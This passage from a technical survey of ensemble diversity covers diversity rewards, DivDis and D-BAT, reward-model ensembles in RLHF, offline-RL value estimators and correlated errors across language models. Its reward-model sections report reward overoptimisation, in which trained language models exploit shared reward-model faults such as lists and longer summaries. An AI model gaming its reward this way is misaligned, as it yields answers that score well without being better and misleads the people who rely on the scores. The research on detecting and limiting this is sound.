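| Probabilities of the correct class | Average loss | Diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
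| 0.30, 0.30, 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

Diversity increases in both cases, but the ensemble loss rises in the first and falls in the second. The overall effect depends on how many answers of each kind the networks give. Large networks give many confident, correct answers. An ensemble of ResNet-50 networks had a confidence above 90% on about 55% of ImageNet's validation images, and about 95% of those answers were correct. The share of confident, correct answers is often higher on training images, because large networks can fit nearly all of them.

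A reward that spread only the wrong answers would avoid this harm, but we cannot know during training which test answers will be wrong. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Abe and colleagues measured the spread of answers in an ensemble rewarded for diversity, and checked whether an ordinary ensemble classified the image correctly. The ordinary ensemble was already right on most of the images where diversity increased. The same was true of small networks and random forests. Small networks can still benefit from the reward because more of their answers are wrong or uncertain without it.

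If this explanation is right, rewarding diversity should do less harm with squared error, where predictions can move in opposite directions without changing their mean. The researchers trained large WideResNet and DenseNet ensembles on CIFAR labels with squared error instead of cross-entropy, and 12 of the 16 ensembles with a diversity reward improved. This supports the explanation, although the task was still image classification. Squared error does not remove the risk of learner collusion.

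In a second check, label smoothing, which trains networks towards less extreme probabilities, reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell as the reward grew. Excess confidence may therefore be only part of the problem. When γ is close to −1, the weaker networks may also get too little training signal, as Lin and colleagues found in jointly trained ensembles.

Nobody has confirmed why penalizing diversity does little harm to large networks. Abe and colleagues suggest that making the networks agree reduces the variance of their predictions, much as making them larger would, but they did not test this.

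### How far the finding extends

The experiments rewarded only differences in outputs, not differences in weights, internal features or gradients, and they always averaged probabilities rather than raw scores. The data were photographs, apart from one table of measurements used to predict forest cover. On the forest data, the smallest networks improved with a diversity reward and the largest got worse. Networks of intermediate size had mixed results, and one of these sizes improved with a moderate reward but got worse with a strong one. The change from helpful to harmful is therefore gradual, and a developer can't tell where it happens from the name of an architecture.

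The results were similar on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs collected the same way as CIFAR-10. But these photographs differ only mildly from the training data, and a developer may want diversity most when the difference is large.

### Diversity from mixed architectures

Combining different architectures adds diversity without making any network worse, so Abe and colleagues ran a separate study with networks that had already been trained independently. They formed 1,477 mixed ensembles from 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet, grouping networks with similar performance. They compared these with 25 ensembles whose members shared one architecture.

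When the members were equally good on average, mixed ensembles usually had a lower loss, which agrees with Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' results. But the ensembles with the lowest loss had the best members and very little diversity. The same was true on blurred, noisy or otherwise unfamiliar photographs. A developer with a large collection of trained networks would therefore usually do better to combine the best four than the four that differ most.

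In random forests, by contrast, the best forest was also the most diverse. In ensembles of random feature models trained on handwritten digits, diversity rose with model size until the models were large enough to fit every training label, and then fell. The ensemble kept improving throughout, at first because its members became more diverse and later because they became more accurate. Ensembles of ResNets showed a similar rise and fall in diversity as the networks became wider or deeper.

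### An ensemble or one larger model

If the best ensembles have little diversity, a developer might do as well with one larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single WideResNet-18-4. The two had nearly the same Brier score (a squared error for predicted probabilities), about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1.

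The ensemble of four networks and the single larger network also tended to improve on the same images. The researchers calculated how much each one reduced the error of a single ResNet-18 on every image, and the two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. The improvements from two ensembles of equal performance were about as similar.

People often prefer ensembles because their disagreement is supposed to reveal unfamiliar inputs. To test this, Abe and colleagues divided an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

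uncertainty of the average = average individual uncertainty + variance between networks.

They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. Suppose one network gives "broken" 90% and another gives it 10%. Each has an uncertainty of 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, and their average, 50%, has an uncertainty of 0.5. The other 0.32 is the variance between the two networks. If both networks had given 50%, the average would still have an uncertainty of 0.5, but the variance would be zero.

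Ensembles disagreed more on unfamiliar photographs, mainly because the individual networks were less certain about them. When the networks' average individual uncertainty was the same, ensembles disagreed by almost the same amount on familiar and unfamiliar photographs. The disagreement therefore added little warning beyond the individual networks' own uncertainty.

Ensembles also did no better on unfamiliar photographs than single networks that were equally accurate on familiar ones. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar photographs predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones quite closely, and the ensembles followed the same trend, including those that combined different architectures. The ensembles were still more accurate on unfamiliar photographs than their own members.

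Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles useful, because they are a simple and reliable way to improve a network, and a single model that performs as well can be difficult to train. Dern and colleagues later gave a theoretical basis for the comparison with larger models, but two of them had also worked on the 2022 study, so this is not independent support. Dwaracherla and colleagues' work suggests an important qualification, because the largest benefits from random priors appeared in joint predictions about several inputs, while Abe and colleagues scored predictions one image at a time. A single larger network also provides no backup if it fails or becomes unavailable.

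### When several rules fit the labels

In most of these experiments, the training labels largely determined the right answers on the test images. Diversity can help more when the training procedure is underspecified, so that several rules fit the labels equally well but give different answers on new inputs.

If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, a network can get every label right by recognising either the animal or the background. If the background is easier to learn, all the networks in an ordinary ensemble may use it, and they will then all call a cow on sand a camel. A network that uses the animal instead is just as accurate on the training photographs, and it gives the ensemble at least one correct answer for the cow on sand.

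*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this example to introduce DivDis, a method that looks for such alternative rules. The method needs unlabelled photographs from the new setting, including some with unusual combinations such as cows on sand. A single network has several final layers, called heads, and each head acts as a component by giving its own answer. Training fits every head to the labelled photographs and makes the heads' answers statistically independent on the unlabelled ones.

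Independence works better here than plain disagreement. Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's, and is zero if the answers are independent.

| Rules used by two heads | Unlabelled photographs on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the background | 0% | 0.69 |
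| One uses the background, the other gives the opposite answer | 100% | 0.69 |
| One uses the background, the other the animal | 50% | 0 |

Maximum disagreement would favour the second row, where both heads depend on the background and neither recognises an animal. Minimum mutual information favours the third. The full loss is

sum of the heads' losses on labelled data + λ₁ × mutual information for each pair + λ₂ × imbalance of each head's answers.

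The last term in DivDis penalises a head if the proportions of its answers are far from what the developer expects. Without this term, a head could answer "cow" to every unlabelled photograph and have zero mutual information with any other head, since its answer would never change.

After training, the developer chooses one head. In the example, one labeled photograph of a cow on sand would show that the animal head is right. Averaging the heads would discard this information. If one head gave "cow" 95% and the other 5%, their average would be an uninformative 50%.

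Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of water birds and land birds in front of water or land. They removed water birds on land and land birds on water from the labelled data, so the background predicted every training label. The scores below are accuracies on the worst of the four bird-background combinations, with two components in each case.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
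|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, then choosing a member with extra labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between members hardly helped the ordinary ensemble because neither had learned a good rule. DivDis usually used 16 extra labels to choose, but with only four it did better than two methods that trained further on 128. It also reached over 75% accuracy on the images of digits and vehicles from the earlier work on simplicity bias, where standard methods did no better than guessing when the digit perfectly predicted the training label.

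The results were less consistent on other data. On Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection in tissue images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, DivDis was 90.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the best of five alternatives. On portraits of celebrities, its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%. A competing method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% when tuned for average accuracy.

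### Training a second network to disagree

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a related method, D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after another. The first learns from the labels in the ordinary way. The second must also fit the labels, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled photographs. For two classes, the penalty on a photograph is

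−ln(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for the same class. The expression in brackets is the probability that they would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Suppose the first network uses the background and gives "camel" 90% for a cow on sand. If the second network also gives "camel" 90%, the probability of disagreement is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network gives "camel" 10%, the probability is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. The second network can therefore lower the penalty by recognising the animal, which also fits every labelled photograph. Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that if two features predict the labels equally well and the first network uses only one, the second will use only the other. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the two features occur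 in different combinations.

In the experiments, two networks were trained and the one with higher validation accuracy was chosen. The unlabelled images came either from the same source as the test images or from a different one.

| Test | Ordinary network | D-BAT, same source | D-BAT, different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits paired with clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits paired with vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
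| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

In the first two tests, the digit predicted every training label but none of the test labels. D-BAT helped most when the unlabelled images resembled the test images. On the vehicles, most of the gain disappeared when the unlabelled images did not resemble the test images. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects with no such planted shortcut, a single network's accuracy hardly changed.

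Choosing one of the two networks sometimes worked better than averaging them. On Camelyon17, the chosen network's accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 91.9% for the average. On Waterbirds, the figures were 88.7% and 87.5%. When one component follows a misleading rule, averaging keeps some of its mistakes. On Office-Home, however, averaging worked better.

Disagreement can still serve as a warning when nobody can choose among the ensemble's members. In another test, ensembles of four networks trained on five of CIFAR-10's classes classified photographs from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles were often more than 90% confident in their answers, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 70%. On the five classes they had learned, D-BAT ensembles were only slightly less accurate, at 91.2% compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

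A poor choice of unlabelled images can make the method fail. Suppose all the unlabelled animal photographs carry a date stamp and the labelled ones do not. The second network could use the background in both sets and reverse its answer when it detects the stamp. It would fit the labels and disagree with the first network as required, without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning a different feature.

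### Different behaviour around the training data

A developer without suitable unlabelled data can try to make components respond differently to small changes in the training inputs. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, do this with input gradients, which describe how a network's output changes as each input value changes. For every pair of networks, they add a penalty equal to λ times the squared cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients, averaged over the training examples.

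In the earlier example, the models scored an X-ray from its outline and density, which were always equal in training. If one model weights them 0.7 and 0.3 and the other 0.3 and 0.7, the squared cosine between their weights is 0.52. If the weights are 1 and 0 in one model and 0 and 1 in the other, it is 0. Both pairs of models fit the training data exactly, so the penalty can separate the models without making either less accurate on that data. The first model would then use only the outline and the second only the density.

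This is an important difference from negative correlation learning, which rewards different answers on the training examples themselves. Ross and colleagues tested negative correlation learning on artificial data with large gaps between the examples. They found that a weak penalty left two networks with the same decision boundary, while a strong one reduced one network to guessing. Only carefully chosen penalty strengths produced two accurate but different networks. Local independence produced different boundaries even with a very small λ.

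They also compared ensembles of small networks on five tables of real data. One test split the examples at random. A harder one trained the networks on the half of the examples closest to the centre of the data and tested them on examples farther out. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Data | Random split, ordinary | Random split, locally independent | Farther out, ordinary | Farther out, locally independent |
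|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The clear gains were on two data sets, mostly on examples unlike those in training. On the sonar data, the average correlation between members' errors on examples farther from the training data fell from about 1 to 0.5, but the ensemble did no better. This can happen if the members also become less accurate.

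These networks had only one hidden layer, so the results are weak evidence about large ones. The method also assumes that small changes in any direction produce plausible inputs. This assumption can fail for photographs, where most small pixel changes look like noise and do not turn grass into sand.

### What can choose among the rules

Choosing between the animal rule and the background rule requires information that ordinary held-out data doesn't provide. With DivDis, this takes the fewest labels when people label the photographs on which its heads differ most. Labelling randomly chosen photographs also works, but the heads will agree on many of them. A person can also inspect a heat map showing which parts of a photograph influence each head, and reject a head that responds mainly to the background. This requires no new labels, but the person must know which parts of the image should matter.

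Once a developer has chosen a head, the others are no longer useful as backups. The background head would be wrong on exactly the photographs for which the developer rejected it.

The methods also cannot recover a rule that conflicts with the training labels, because each component must fit them. In the earlier X-ray examples, DivDis might find one head that uses the splint and another that uses the fracture, but both would miss the hairline fractures that the doctors missed. Extra labels from the same doctors would not expose that mistake, so the labels used to choose between the heads would need to come from a more reliable source, such as a later scan.

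## Ensembles of reward models and value estimators

In most of the examples so far, nobody chose inputs for their ensemble scores. When a developer makes an ensemble's score the goal for another system, however, the search for high scores also finds inputs that the components overrate. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and an ensemble scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest is about 2.5 too high on average. With 1,000 answers, it is about 3.2 too high.

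### Reward models

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a score for a whole answer instead of probabilities for the next word. It learns from preferences. If it gives the preferred answer a score of r⁺ and the other a score of r⁻, its loss is

−ln(1/(1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻))).

The fraction is the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer, which is 73% for scores of 2 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding any constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves its loss unchanged. In an ensemble that uses the lowest score, a component whose scores are all 10 points above another's has no influence, because its score is never the lowest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this with a small penalty that keeps each pair of scores centred near zero.

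Developers use reward models in two main ways. Best-of-K selection generates K answers to a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Both can lead to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers starts to fall.

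*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar failure in a small simulated world with two rooms. The true reward was for staying in one room, and the agent that collected the training data mostly stayed there. The data therefore included little about the other room, and the learned reward wrongly gave some places in it high scores. When the researchers froze this reward and trained new agents on it, some did much better than the first agent, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When they instead trained new agents on the average of five reward networks, every agent did at least as well as the first. The networks had made different mistakes in the unfamiliar room, so averaging reduced the falsely high scores.

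### Three ways to combine the scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this defence for language models trained on preferences. A reward model with 7 billion weights, called the gold model, labelled pairs of answers in place of human judges. The researchers then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labelled pairs. These differed only in the random initial weights of their last layer and the order of their training examples.

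The researchers compared three rules for combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus λ times the variance. The table shows the results of each rule on invented scores, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5 | 1.5 from all | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fools one model | 1 | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
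| Fools every model | 1 | 3 from all | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The average ranks the second answer above the good one, but the two cautious rules do not. All three rules choose the third answer if it is available.

With best-of-K selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. When a random quarter of the labels were reversed to imitate disagreement between people, the improvement was up to 75%. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the average did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

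These results are encouraging, but the experiment left out the most difficult kind of error, where labellers all make the same mistake, as when doctors all miss the same fracture. The gold model both labelled the training data and judged the results, so whatever it preferred counted as right. The only wrong labels were ones reversed at random, and random mistakes do much less harm than mistakes that follow a pattern.

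### Different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from real people and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Language models first learn from a large body of general text (pretraining), then adapt to a task in a shorter stage (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained five models with different random seeds, which also gave each model a different sample of the text. They fine-tuned each model five times, making 25 reward models for every task and model size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

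The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out preferences. The largest models, with 3 billion weights, averaged 71.4% accuracy on the summary pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, on both the Reddit summaries and the helpful replies. The preference data had left much of the models' behaviour undetermined, as in the underspecified training procedures that D'Amour and colleagues studied.

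The researchers then built ensembles of five and used them to select summaries. They used a larger reward model to judge how often the selected summary was better than one from the original language model.

| Used for selection | Selected summary judged better |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

Giving the members different pretraining more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble. Lion and colleagues found something similar with image classifiers: networks that shared the start of their training were less useful together. In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors.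 Evaluation with a separate language model that had not seen those preferences confirmed the advantage of ensembles, but also showed more overoptimisation.

The rule for combining scores mattered little in these tests. The plain average was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the lowest score did worse overall than the other rules. These results may differ from those of Coste and colleagues because Eisenstein and colleagues selected from at most 64 answers rather than 12,500, which puts less pressure on the reward models.

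### Errors that every component shared

Reward models shared some faults even when their pretraining differed, so ensembles of them rewarded those faults too. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest string of characters they shared with the post. Training summaries to agree with their source made them shorter, because a short summary without numbers contains little that could be wrong.

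The length of the Reddit summaries illustrates how this can happen. People slightly preferred longer summaries, so every reward model could learn to reward length. In a hypothetical ensemble of five models, each extra word adds an average of 0.01 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across the models. For a summary 300 words longer than usual, the average score rises by 3 and the standard deviation by only 0.3. Subtracting the standard deviation therefore removes only a tenth of the false reward, whatever the length. Subtracting half the variance eventually makes the score fall, because variance grows with the square of the extra length, but in this example the penalised score keeps rising until the summary is 10,000 words longer than usual.

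Eisenstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Reinforcement learning moves the answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way and so disagree too little to reveal the error. McKinney and colleagues' ensemble worked because its networks extrapolated differently.

### Cheaper ensembles and later tests

Scoring every answer with several large models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a single reward model with three separate last layers, each giving its own score. It reproduced overoptimisation with an ordinary reward model and reported that the three-score version largely prevented it. However, all three scores depend on the same internal features, so this design cannot correct a fault in those features.

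Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained a small language model against several kinds of reward model. With a single reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. They also tested ensembles of four reward models that differed in their random seeds, using the same three rules as Coste and colleagues, and a method that averages the weights of three reward models. Their own method copies parts of one reward model into eight experts, trains these with a router, and then averages the experts' weights back into a single model. The best versions of this method generally had higher gold scores than all the ensembles, although their scores still fell after peaking.

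The method gives up redundancy, since a single merged model leaves no other component's output to compare with its own. The gold model in this test was larger than the others but was trained on the same preferences, so it could not reveal a fault that all of them had picked up from those preferences. Many of the reward models were also weak. In a separate test on pairs of helpful answers, where guessing is right 50% of the time, the single model was right on 44.6%, the averaged ensemble on 55.0% and the best merged model on 57.6%.

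### What disagreement cannot reveal

Faults like these survive because averaging does not remove the common error and disagreement does not measure it. Afrin and Shihab, in their August 2026 preprint, also calculate how much disagreement to expect. For M components whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, it is

σ²(1 − ρ)(M − 1)/M.

The expected disagreement and the variance of the average error add up to σ², the error variance of each component, as the ambiguity decomposition requires. For five components with σ² = 1 and uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0), the variance of the average error is 0.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If the correlation rises to ρ = 0.8, the variance rises to 0.84 and the disagreement falls to 0.16. So for a given individual accuracy, components agree more when their average is less reliable.

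Scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the reward models share, and that error can change which answer a search selects. Suppose three reward models give a long answer 4, 5 and 6, and a short answer 2, 3 and 4. The answers might deserve 5 and 3, with the models' individual errors canceling in the average. Or they might deserve 2 and 3, with every model also adding 3 points to the long answer for its length. The six scores fit both cases equally well, but choosing the higher average selects the better answer in the first case and the worse one in the second.

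This also makes disagreement less useful for choosing which examples people should label. Krogh and Vedelsby's networks learned a square wave faster when examples were chosen this way. But Gleave and Irving reported in 2022 that the method did no better than random choice for language reward models, and that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Afrin and Shihab's pilot, with three training runs, was too small to settle the question.

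### How much error a search can find

Afrin and Shihab also derive a limit on how much best-of-K selection overstates quality. Let z_k be the ensemble's average error on answer k, after removing any constant that applies to every answer to that prompt. Let v be the variance of these errors, and assume for now that they are normally distributed. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest error is no more than the sum of all K exponentials exp(t z_k). Each of these has an expected value of exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

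expected largest error ≤ (ln K)/t + tv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals

√(2v ln K).

The selected answer's error cannot exceed the largest error, so this also limits the expected overstatement. The table gives the limit when each component's error has a variance of 1.

| Components | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
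| Five, ρ = 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Five components with an error correlation of 0.8 are hardly safer than one. The upper limit on the expected largest error is lower for five uncorrelated components scoring 10,000 answers than for the five correlated ones scoring 10. For K = 100 answers, with normal errors that are independent from one answer to the next, the expected largest error itself is about 1.1 with uncorrelated components and 2.3 with correlated ones.

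If every score is within a fixed limit of the answer's true quality, the answer a search picks can be worse than the best one by up to twice that limit. The search picks a worse answer only if the error in its score exceeds the error in the better answer's score by at least the difference in quality. The loss is largest when the worse answer is overrated by the full limit and the better one is underrated by the full limit.

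Extreme errors must be no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v, though the errors themselves do not have to be normal. Measuring the variance does not establish this. The assumption must also hold for the answers that the search considers. Best-of-K selection from an unchanged language model can meet this condition. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so an error that is small on its original answers may be large on the lists and long summaries it learns to write. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to a search that adapts as it goes, provided the assumption still holds after every step. They do not claim that the result covers a language model trained against the ensemble.

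### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested every ensemble that can be formed from five reward models on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and only 3% of its solutions were correct. On the 120 test problems, the ensemble of all five selected a correct solution 12 times using the average score and 13 times using the lowest, compared with 9 times for the best single reward model. None of the six rules they compared for combining scores was reliably better than averaging. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced the overstatement.

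An earlier test used four reward models from three model families, with an effective number of only about 1.5. For one of two language models, using all four reward models instead of one lowered the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80, but the lost quality fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. An ensemble can give a less inflated score without choosing much better answers. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers measured quality with another reward model and did not test every combination.

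### Value estimators

Reinforcement learning has a related problem when an agent must learn from a fixed record of past behaviour, for example because trial and error would be dangerous. A value estimator is a network that predicts the total future reward, Q(s, a), from taking action a in situation s. For each recorded step, its training target is

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action that the agent would now take there, and γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less.

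The target contains the estimator's own prediction, so a mistake at one step can spread to earlier steps. The agent also prefers actions with high predicted values. If the estimator greatly overrates an action that was never tried in the record, the agent will plan to take it, and the false value will enter the targets for earlier steps, with no new experience to correct it.

Developers train several estimators and act on a cautious combination of their predictions, such as the lowest or the average minus the standard deviation. This relies on the estimators disagreeing more about actions missing from the recorded data than about actions in it.

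### Shared and separate targets

With a shared target, every component learns from r plus γ times the ensemble's cautious combined estimate of the next step's value. With separate targets, component i learns from r + γQ_i(s′, a′), using its own prediction, and the developer combines the predictions only when choosing actions. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that most earlier methods used shared targets and showed that these targets can make the value estimates too optimistic.

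For example, suppose the components' values for action B have a standard deviation of 1. Because of how the networks generalise, raising a network's value for B by 1 lowers its prediction for action A by 0.8. The predictions for A also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

With separate targets, each component uses its own value for B. The standard deviation for A is then √(0.5² + 0.8²) = 0.94, so the cautious value of A is 0.94 below the average. With a shared target, every component uses the cautious value of B, which is 1 lower. This raises all their predictions for A by 0.8. The components disagree about A only for the unrelated reasons, so the developer subtracts just 0.5. The cautious value of A is therefore 0.3 higher than it would have been without any caution.

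The spread is misleading here because the components no longer pass on their differences, so it reflects only the latest step and leaves out the uncertainty about everything that follows. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved the general result for infinitely wide networks. They also simulated 1,000 random problems with linear estimators, and in 221 of them the shared target raised at least one value that it should have lowered. With separate targets, the subtracted quantity is always a standard deviation, so it can't be negative.

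The methods had to learn to guide a simulated four-legged robot through mazes, using only records of it wandering along other paths. In one version of the largest maze, 64 estimators with separate targets scored 72.6, four scored 46.8, and the best earlier method scored 39.6. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely on the maze tasks, whether they had 4 or 64 members, although their code differed from the separate-target version by only two lines. On simpler running tasks, going from 4 to 64 estimators brought no clear gain.

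Estimators that shared most of their layers were much less reliable in the mazes and failed with most settings. The reward model with three last layers had done well in its own test, but that test did not require uncertainty to build up over many steps.

### Pushing the estimators' gradients apart

In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) found that simply using many estimators and taking the lowest prediction worked surprisingly well. For normally distributed predictions, the lowest of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 500 is about 3 below. A larger ensemble therefore gives a lower, more cautious estimate wherever its members disagree. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this method, SAC-N, often needs a large ensemble to perform reliably.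 It needed 500 estimators on one task with a simulated hopping robot.

An and colleagues traced this to the estimators' gradients, which describe how the predicted value changes with the action. All estimators learn to agree on recorded actions, and if their gradients there are also equal, they agree on nearby unrecorded actions too. Moving a small distance k from a recorded action in direction w changes estimator i's prediction by about k(w · g_i), where g_i is its gradient. The variance among the estimators is then k² times the variance of w · g_i, which is zero if the gradients are equal.

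For instance, two estimators might both give a recorded action a value of 10. If both have a slope of 2, they both predict 11 for an action half a unit higher, so taking the lowest prediction doesn't make the estimate more cautious. If their slopes are 2 and −2, they predict 11 and 9, and the lowest prediction is 9.

An and colleagues' method, EDAC, adds a penalty proportional to the average cosine between pairs of gradients. The cosine is smallest when two gradients point in opposite directions, whereas the squared cosine, which Ross and colleagues had penalised, is smallest when they are at right angles. For N estimators, the average cosine can't fall below −1/(N − 1), the same limit as for error correlations, and it reaches that limit when the gradients, scaled to length 1, add up to zero. The penalty applies only to gradients, so the estimators can still agree on recorded actions.

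EDAC averaged 85.2 on 18 data sets from simulated running and hopping robots, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. SAC-N averaged 84.5, and CQL, the best earlier method, averaged 73.7. The penalty's main benefit was making large ensembles unnecessary. On the hopping tasks, EDAC needed fewer than 50 estimators, while SAC-N needed 200 to 500. The penalty helped more when data were scarce. On a task in which a robot hand learns to turn a pen from 25 human demonstrations, EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-N scored 9.5.

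As with random priors, the extra disagreement shows only that data are missing. EDAC's estimators also share a target, the lowest of their predictions. Its tests did not include the mazes in which Ghasemipour and colleagues' shared targets failed, so its results do not show whether different gradients would prevent that failure.

### Choosing a remedy

Using the lowest score takes no extra computation once an ensemble exists. It works if at least one component does not overrate a bad output, but it does not correct an error that all components share. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, it did better than the average when the search was very large or the labels were noisy, but not consistently in smaller searches.

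Pretraining each reward model separately reduces the error they share, and it has the best evidence of any way to build the ensemble. It also takes the most compute, because it repeats the longest stage of training for each model. Using reward models from different developers would avoid the extra pretraining, but the four models from three families had a low effective number, which suggests that different origins guarantee little diversity. Ensembles of separately pretrained models also learned to reward lists and long summaries, probably because their members were still trained on the same preferences.

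Of these remedies, only an outside check on quality can reveal the shared error. The check might be the known answer to a mathematics problem, a test that runs a program, or new human judgments. It has to use answers produced after optimisation, because the reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' study looked equally good on the original preferences. Counting lists before and after training would have exposed one of the faults in that study. The check must also stay separate from the score being optimised, or optimisation will start to exploit the check's errors too. For an agent trained on a fixed dataset, the most direct check is to let it act, but that may be the danger the developer wanted to avoid.

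Another reward model is a poor substitute for such a check. Afrin and Shihab show that independent errors in the checking model look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. In a simulation where the true variance of the average error was 0.625, a noisy check raised the estimate to 1.626. Using two checks with independent errors brought it back to 0.623. The errors of real checking models may not be independent, and two models from different families tended to rank open-ended answers in opposite orders. For the mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used exact answers as one of the two checks, but they had only 80 pairs of solutions and estimate that guaranteeing a useful limit on the error would take about 100,000.

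## Committees of language models

Developers usually train every member of a reward-model committee on the same preferences, but a committee of language models can combine models from rival companies, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Each company collects its own text and human feedback, so these models do not strictly share one training signal. However, much of the text comes from the same public internet, and most of the models have the same basic architecture. Developers can tell whether the models are diverse enough to correct one another only by comparing their errors.

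### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the paper took only the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
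| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong options were chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above that level | 100% | 97.5% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company, shared a base architecture, or were both more accurate. On HELM, a shared company raised expected agreement by about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had an expected agreement 13.5 points higher than two models of average accuracy.

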